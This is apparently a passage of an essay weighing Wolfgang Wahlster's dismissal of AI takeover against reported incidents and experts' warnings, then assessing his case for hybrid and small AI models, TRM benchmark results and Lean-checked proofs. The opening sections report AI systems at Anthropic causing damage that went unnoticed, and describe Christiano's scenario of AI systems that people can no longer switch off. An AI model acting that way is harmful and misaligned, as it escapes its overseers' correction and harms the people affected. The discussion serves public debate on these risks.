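The incidents are still far from a takeover. People discovered them, changed their procedures and told those affected. Severe cases also seem to be rare. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as bad as the four. But in many of those transcripts the model had no chance to do such damage, and Anthropic used Claude itself to review the 9.2 million flagged by a first scan. The British trial suggests that the rate can be much higher when models have the opportunity.

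Anthropic's first search missed one of the four incidents, which happened in January 2026. The company found it only after going through more transcripts in August. This supports what Wahlster said in 2015 about strange behaviour going unnoticed.

### Insiders who warn

Wahlster's point about outsiders was historically inaccurate in part even in 2015, because eminent researchers had made many of the bold claims about AI. Herbert Simon made the bold prediction of 1960, and Edward Feigenbaum led the promotion of expert systems. Popular writers may have amplified such claims.

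The point fails as a reply to today's warnings, because some of them come from leading researchers. In November 2026 Hinton, who helped introduce back-propagation, hosted three evenings of talks in Toronto. The AI Safety Foundation's *The Hinton Lectures 2026* (2026) announced them as a series for the general public. The lecturer was Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback who had just joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation.

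Christiano began by saying that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years, Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless*. He meant a situation in which AI systems pursue goals and run the world as humans do now, and anyone who wanted to stop them would be as powerless as a private person trying to stop the US military. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that Christiano put the risk for the next year at about 10%. Hinton also spoke about how hard it is to make AI pursue the aims its makers intend, and Field (2026) calls both men's messages chilling in *Sock puppets*.

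Their standing doesn't make them right. Hinton was wrong about radiologists, and Christiano's figure is a personal judgement that is hard to check. Even if his 10% is correct, there is a 90% chance of a year without a takeover, so a 2027 without one would be only slight evidence against him. Experts also disagree. Deutschlandfunk's *Forscher warnen vor Super-KI* (2026) describes a growing number of AI developers who warn of human extinction, and other specialists who consider the warnings exaggerated. Both groups include people with the credentials Wahlster asked for, so anyone who wants to know which is right has to look at the arguments.

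### Wahlster and his colleagues since 2015

Wahlster's position on existential risk is still known from the 2015 interview. He has remained a public figure since ChatGPT appeared, but he is not known to have repeated or withdrawn the phrase "science fiction" between 2023 and 2026. The topics in London Speaker Bureau's *Interview with Wolfgang Wahlster* (2023) include jobs, regulation and the limits he would set for AI. In *Künstliche Intelligenz*, a talk on AI for medium-sized companies, Wahlster (2024) presented AI as assistance with physical and mental work, much as he had in 2015. In October 2026 Informationsdienst Wissenschaft (2026) announced a video in which he surveys the history, strengths and prospects of German AI research.

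Hans Uszkoreit, his longtime colleague at DFKI, discussed the dangers on the television talk show *Markus Lanz* that same month. According to Express' *Als Expertin über „relativ katastrophale Untergangsszenarien“ durch die KI spricht* (2026), Uszkoreit described the rapid pace of development, and the conversation covered both risks and progress. The Kölner Stadt-Anzeiger headlined an article *Ist KI schon superintelligent?* ("Is AI already superintelligent?", 2026). In 2015 Meyer had asked only whether companies' research might one day produce superintelligent AI.

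DFKI's current leaders sound closer to Wahlster. When a Bavarian broadcaster asked whether AI was killing our future, chief executive Antonio Krüger answered "no" and stressed AI's economic value for Europe (Saarland University, 2025). But he also contributed to an international scientific report on the safety of advanced AI (DFKI, *AI Safety Report erscheint als Auftakt zum AI Action Summit in Paris*, 2025). Andreas Dengel, managing director in Kaiserslautern, argues in a DFKI statement that the future of AI depends less on how intelligent machines become than on whether people give them enough guidance and feedback and embed them in society.

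In 2024 and 2025 the federal research ministry, which had earlier funded DFKI, paid for *Uncontrollable artificial intelligence*, a research project at the German technology assessment institute ITAS on whether AI could escape control and threaten humanity's existence.

### The best reply open to Wahlster

Wahlster could make a better argument from the same history if he dropped the point about outsiders. Insiders have exaggerated since 1960, so Hinton's and Christiano's credentials don't exempt their forecasts from doubt. Even great mathematical skill isn't evidence that a system will seize power. The incidents at Anthropic look a lot like the dangers he named in 2015: unreliable systems, human error and behaviour that nobody noticed in time. On this view, engineers need better security and better tests, and talk of a takeover distracts them.

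This is a reasonable case for treating a takeover as unproven, but not for calling it "science fiction", which would require some reason to think it can't happen. Wahlster's remedies also assume that people stay in charge. An operator can reject a proposal he doesn't understand, and Wahlster insisted that a pilot must be able to switch off a faulty autopilot. Christiano worries about systems that people can no longer switch off, and Wahlster said nothing in 2015 to explain why such systems are impossible.

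## The essay of 2025: alternating methods and the case for hybrid AI

About ten years after the Computerwoche interview, Wahlster used the same history to forecast which methods would lead next. His essay "Compact, hybrid and autonomous" appeared in Plattform Lernende Systeme's *AI in Europe*, a collection in which German specialists discuss how Europe can compete with the United States and China. The essay is undated, but he probably wrote it in the last three months of 2025, because he mentions a model whose paper came out in October 2025 and describes refining the federal government's high-tech agenda as a task for "next year".

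He sees a new wave forming around small language models, which have far fewer parameters than the leading ones and usually serve a narrow field. He expects developers to combine them with symbolic methods and let the resulting systems plan and act by themselves. The incidents at Anthropic leave little doubt that AI systems now act by themselves, though the systems involved ran on large models. The other two parts of the forecast, small models and hybrid methods, are independent of each other and need a closer look.

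### The pendulum

Wahlster compares the last fifty years of AI research to a pendulum that swings between purely symbolic and purely numerical methods. The symbolic methods he lists are rule systems, logic solvers and knowledge graphs, which store facts as a network of things and their relations, and the numerical ones are neural networks and several other statistical techniques. He writes that each time, a few "AI prophets" raised the expectations of industry and government, the favoured methods fell short, and the pendulum swung back.

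The record shows fewer swings than this suggests. Symbolic methods led the field from 1975 until about 1990, and numerical methods then gradually took over. That is one swing in fifty years, and Wahlster now expects a swing back. His 2015 list of booms, from neural networks to expert systems to machine learning, has one more change of direction, but it fits the chronology only if the first boom means the neural networks of the late 1950s and 1960s, which predate that period.

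Disappointment also explains only why a method is abandoned, not why another replaces it. Investors abandoned expert systems around 1990, but neural networks stayed on the margins for another two decades, until they worked much better than the alternatives.

Wahlster calls the pendulum "eternal" in the same heading where he declares hybrid methods king. If the pendulum never stops, it will pass through the hybrid middle and continue to the symbolic side, but if it comes to rest there in the middle, the earlier swings are a poor guide to what happens next.

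He reports a broad consensus among leading researchers that the best AI systems are now often hybrid. Other contributors to *AI in Europe* agree. Kristian Kersting, who also works with DFKI, wants investment in neuro-symbolic and hybrid models, and Ute Schmid of the University of Bamberg sees new research mainly in combinations of language models with classic AI methods. But they are a small group, and some have a stake in the claim. Kersting writes that Europe could go its own way while American and Chinese companies concentrate on scale, and people who can't afford the largest computers have a reason to hope that scale won't determine who succeeds. The claim is also hard to test. Plattform Lernende Systeme's 2023 explainer on hybrid AI lists a lack of benchmarks among the field's problems.

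### How a hybrid system works

Suppose the manager of a small clinic types a request for a roster for her three employees, Ana, Ben and Mara. She needs at least two people on Monday night and at least two on Tuesday night. Mara is away on Tuesday, and Ana can't work two nights in a row.

A language model reads the request and turns it into constraints. For each person and night there is a variable *x*, which equals 1 if that person works and 0 if not:

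- *x*(Ana, Mon) + *x*(Ben, Mon) + *x*(Mara, Mon) ≥ 2
- *x*(Ana, Tue) + *x*(Ben, Tue) + *x*(Mara, Tue) ≥ 2
- *x*(Mara, Tue) = 0
- *x*(Ana, Mon) + *x*(Ana, Tue) ≤ 1

A solver, a symbolic program, then looks for values that satisfy all four lines. Without Mara, Tuesday night needs both Ana and Ben. Ana must therefore have Monday off, which leaves Ben and Mara for Monday. No other roster works. Finally, the language model puts the result into ordinary words.

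The language model reads the manager's message, which the solver can't do. The solver produces the roster. The language model could write one directly, but with forty employees it might easily produce a plausible roster that breaks a rule.

The weak point is the translation. Perhaps the manager meant that nobody may work two nights in a row, and the language model applied the rule to Ana alone. The solver would then reason correctly from the wrong rule and approve a roster in which Ben works both nights. Given the right rule, it would have found that no valid roster exists, because three people could fill at most three shifts and the clinic needs four. In *What Can Computers Do Now?* (2024), Schuering and Schmid raise the general problem that combining two methods may add up their weaknesses, whereas the case for hybrid AI assumes that it will add up their strengths.

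Developers can also put one method inside the other. AlphaGo, which beat the best human players of the board game Go in 2016, searched a tree of possible moves and used neural networks within that search to recognise promising patterns. Plattform Lernende Systeme calls such systems nested, and calls systems cooperative when each part passes its results to the other.

One of its cooperative examples helps pathologists find tumours. A neural network classifies the tissue in a scan, and a symbolic program learns readable rules about where the tissue types lie relative to each other. Schmid, Tresp and colleagues explain the advantage in *Künstliche Intelligenz – Die dritte Welle*, their summary of a session at a German computer science conference in 2020. A program can highlight the part of an image that influenced its decision, but the highlighting often serves only as a plausibility check.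 A verbal explanation can state that the tumour touches fatty tissue, and a pathologist can correct it if it is wrong.

Wahlster's example is Google's Gemini, which he says uses neural networks together with knowledge graphs, though he doesn't explain how. A language model that looks up facts in a knowledge graph uses a symbolic tool, but the model itself may still be entirely neural.

Plattform Lernende Systeme distinguishes two meanings of "hybrid AI". In the narrow sense, a hybrid system combines symbolic AI with machine learning. In the broad sense, it combines machine learning with any formal human knowledge, such as the equations of physics. The broad sense covers many engineering programs that nobody would have called a new wave of AI.

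### Third waves and new phases

Wahlster divides AI by several different criteria. In 2015 he counted booms in expectations, while the essay describes swings between methods without numbering them. He also sorts current AI by purpose. Generative AI produces texts and images, analytical AI interprets them, and agentic AI turns a task into a plan and carries it out. He calls agentic AI the latest trend, but the three exist side by side, and analytical AI can catch mistakes in what generative AI is about to produce. For his October 2026 video, Informationsdienst Wissenschaft used a looser term, major lines of development.

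Others count three waves, as John Launchbury of the military agency DARPA did in 2017. His first was handcrafted knowledge and his second was statistical learning. In the third, contextual adaptation, systems would build models that explain what they observe. Launchbury defined this wave by what the systems could do, so a purely neural system could in principle belong to it.

At the German session of 2020, Ute Schmid and her colleagues also announced a third wave, in which they expected explainable systems that work with people as partners to replace purely data-driven learning. They argued that many fields lack enough good data, and that in many areas law and ethics rule out decisions by a system nobody can inspect. In their conclusion, they connected the third wave with hybrid methods that revive classical AI. Schuering and Thomas Schmid give the simplest version, in which logic comes first,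 data second and hybrid AI third.

These forecasts are a reason to doubt Wahlster's timing. Two years after the German panel, ChatGPT set off the largest numerical boom so far. The panel's complaints about data and explanations were reasonable, but neural networks kept improving as they grew larger. Wahlster gives much the same reasons in 2025, writing that hybrid methods are better at making results explainable and trustworthy, which industry needs.

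Rolf Drechsler's history, as Wenke retells it, has only two stages. Researchers first wrote rules, such as the definition of a chair as something with four legs, a seat and a back. This approach failed because of the exceptions in the real world, and machine learning, which works with probabilities, eventually replaced it.

Andreas Hotho, a professor of data science in Würzburg, offers the best alternative to the pendulum view. In a 2026 interview with Müller in *A New Phase, Not a Full Circle*, he said that researchers never stopped working on rule-based systems but lacked a way for machines to move smoothly between strict rules and uncertain judgements, as people do. Strong language models can now make that transition, so rules have become easier to use again.

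Hotho and Wahlster both expect symbolic methods to matter more, but for different reasons. In Wahlster's pendulum account, people return to symbolic methods because numerical ones disappoint them. Hotho also mentions errors that can't be eliminated from language models, but in his account the revival depends on how good those models have become. The clinic roster example supports his view, because constraint solvers are decades old and only the program that turns a manager's message into constraints is new.

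Hotho thinks it very unlikely that language models will fully replace symbolic reasoning. He says they lose track when a problem involves too many relationships, and that calling external tools could help. He adds that people lose track of such problems too, and that AI has already solved some mathematical problems in ways nobody had seen before.

### The case for small language models

Wahlster writes that large language models remain the best choice for answering questions on any subject. For narrow industrial uses, he says, small models are usually faster, cheaper and easier to run, and they cut the energy needed for training and use by several orders of magnitude, often with no loss of performance.

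He also says that small models invent fewer facts, and attributes the errors of large models mainly to high perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next word. For a text of *N* words, perplexity equals exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ), where *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gave the *i*-th word before seeing it. A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words.

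The argument is plausible, because a model that covers only gearboxes has fewer similar topics to confuse. But low perplexity on texts about gearboxes doesn't make a model's output true, because a model can assign high probability to a false sentence. A narrow model may also do badly when a customer asks about something slightly outside its field.

His remark about data is stronger. He wants developers to train systems on tables, series of measurements and process models as well as texts, since these are the data that companies such as Siemens and SAP have. General models are trained on few of a factory's private measurements, so a small model trained on those measurements may contain information that a large one lacks.

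### What the Tiny Recursive Model can do

The essay's main example of "small but mighty" is the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), which Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) presented in *Less is More*. Wahlster writes that TRM beats many large language models on tests of general intelligence with less than 0.01% of their parameters. TRM has seven million parameters, so the percentage holds only for models with more than 70 billion. DeepSeek R1, which TRM beat, has 671 billion. The sizes of o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it also beat, are not public.

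TRM works on a question *x*, a current answer *y* and a set of numbers *z* that serves as scratch paper. A single two-layer network first updates *z* several times, *z* ← *f*(*x*, *y*, *z*), and then uses it to revise the answer, *y* ← *f*(*y*, *z*). The model repeats this cycle up to a fixed limit. Training compares the answer with the correct solution after each of up to 16 rounds of improvement, so the network learns to improve whatever answer it has.

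Jolicoeur-Martineau trained separate networks for hard Sudokus, mazes and the ARC-AGI puzzles. An ARC-AGI puzzle shows two or three pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. ARC-AGI-2 is a harder version of ARC-AGI-1.

| System | Parameters | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRM | 7 million | 44.6% | 7.8% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 671 billion | 15.8% | 1.3% |
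| o3-mini-high | unknown | 34.5% | 3.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | unknown | 37.0% | 4.9% |
| Grok 4, thinking | 1.7 trillion | 66.7% | 16.0% |
| Special system built on Grok 4 | 1.7 trillion | 79.6% | 29.4% |

On Sudoku, the best version of TRM solved 87.4% of the test puzzles after training on only 1,000, while DeepSeek R1 solved none. That version of TRM solved none of the mazes, for which Jolicoeur-Martineau needed a different design.

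These results are impressive for such a small network, but TRM is not a language model. It can't read or write sentences, and it gives a single fixed answer to each puzzle. It is also neural throughout, so it isn't hybrid in the narrow sense. It supports Wahlster's argument that bigger isn't always better, but has no bearing on his argument for symbolic methods.

The comparison with language models is also uneven. For the ARC puzzles, Jolicoeur-Martineau turned each example into 1,000 variants by recolouring, rotating and shifting the grids, and trained TRM for about three days on four high-end Nvidia chips. The language models had no such training. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the puzzles, notes that TRM's task-specific training happens at test time, meaning that the network adjusts its weights to the worked examples of the puzzles it has to solve.

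Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025), in *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, analyzed a public version of the model that scored 40% by solving 1,000 variants of each puzzle and taking the most common answer. With a single attempt it scored 29.25%. The model also receives an identification number for each puzzle, and when the researchers replaced these numbers with wrong ones, it solved no puzzles. They suggest that the model may use the number to look up a stored procedure for that puzzle, though they didn't look inside the network to confirm this.

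Wahlster attributes TRM's success to "numerous feedback loops" in which the model refines its conclusions. In another test, however, Roye-Azar and colleagues found that accuracy was already 38.25% after the first loop and rose only to 40.5% by the end. Repetition may still help the network learn during training. It also matters more for Sudoku, where accuracy in Jolicoeur-Martineau's tests rose from 63.2% with the fewest repetitions to 87.4% with the best setting.

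Jolicoeur-Martineau suspects that small networks do better here because the data are scarce. A larger network memorises the few examples it has and then fails on new ones. That may help a factory with few measurements, but it doesn't mean that small networks also do better where data are plentiful. *Tiny Autoregressive Recursive Models* (2026) tried to transfer the idea to models that produce their output piece by piece, as most language models do, and found no consistent gains from the full design on small algorithmic tasks.

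Another entry in the same field supports Wahlster's case better. Two NVIDIA researchers won the 2025 ARC Prize competition with a specially trained model of four billion parameters. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that it scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2 at $0.20 per task. According to TechTalks' *Beyond raw intelligence* (2025), the company Poetiq scored 54% on a different hidden set of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles with a system built on large models, at $30.57 per problem. Poetiq's system was more than twice as accurate, at about 150 times the price. A company that makes millions of routine decisions may well prefer the small model.

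ARC Prize (2026) gave a small hybrid system a first milestone prize for its newest test, ARC-AGI-3, which consists of games. The system uses a small open-source language model that writes Python programs, runs them, makes a move and checks the result before it continues. This is close to what Wahlster had in mind. Only open-source entries could win the prize, though, so it doesn't show that such a system beats the largest commercial models.

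### Whether a proof checker makes a system hybrid

The strongest models in December 2026 are large and general, so small models have not taken the lead. The case for hybrid AI is stronger, because mathematicians and AI companies now combine these large models with a symbolic program called Lean. Lean checks proofs written in a formal language. It verifies that every step follows from the earlier ones by fixed rules of logic, and rejects the proof if any step fails.

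In October 2026 an OpenAI system refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that the logic problem 3-SAT takes exponential time to solve. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow writes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the refutation came with a Lean proof. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), Scott Aaronson describes another OpenAI proof, of the Unique Games Conjecture, that also has a Lean version. Wahlster lists solvers for problems like 3-SAT among the symbolic methods, so a learned model found something new about a problem central to symbolic AI.

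In one respect, this is what he predicted. A language model can produce a long argument with a mistake that is hard to see, and Lean can rule such mistakes out. In 2015 he had already recommended using logical proofs to guard against programming errors.

But the word "hybrid" becomes very broad if it covers every model whose output a symbolic program has checked. It would then include a language model with a pocket calculator, which also follows exact rules, and that combination is hardly a new stage in the history of AI. Under such a broad definition, Wahlster's forecast would be almost certain to come true.

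A better test is what the checker does while the system is working. If a model sends Lean an attempt, receives an error message and revises the proof, the two form a cooperative system in the sense of Plattform Lernende Systeme. The same is true if developers reward a model during training for proofs that Lean accepts. If a model finds the whole proof before anyone runs Lean, Lean only checks the proof, and the numerical method alone found it. A Lean proof alone doesn't show which of these happened.

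Lean also has the same limitation as the solver in the clinic. It guarantees that a proof establishes the formal statement, but people still have to check that the formal statement means the same thing as the original conjecture.

Wahlster expects symbolic methods to provide both trust and explanations. The proof assistant Lean provides trust far better than explanations, because a proof can pass every check and still leave mathematicians unsure why the result is true. After the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, researchers posted simpler proofs within days.
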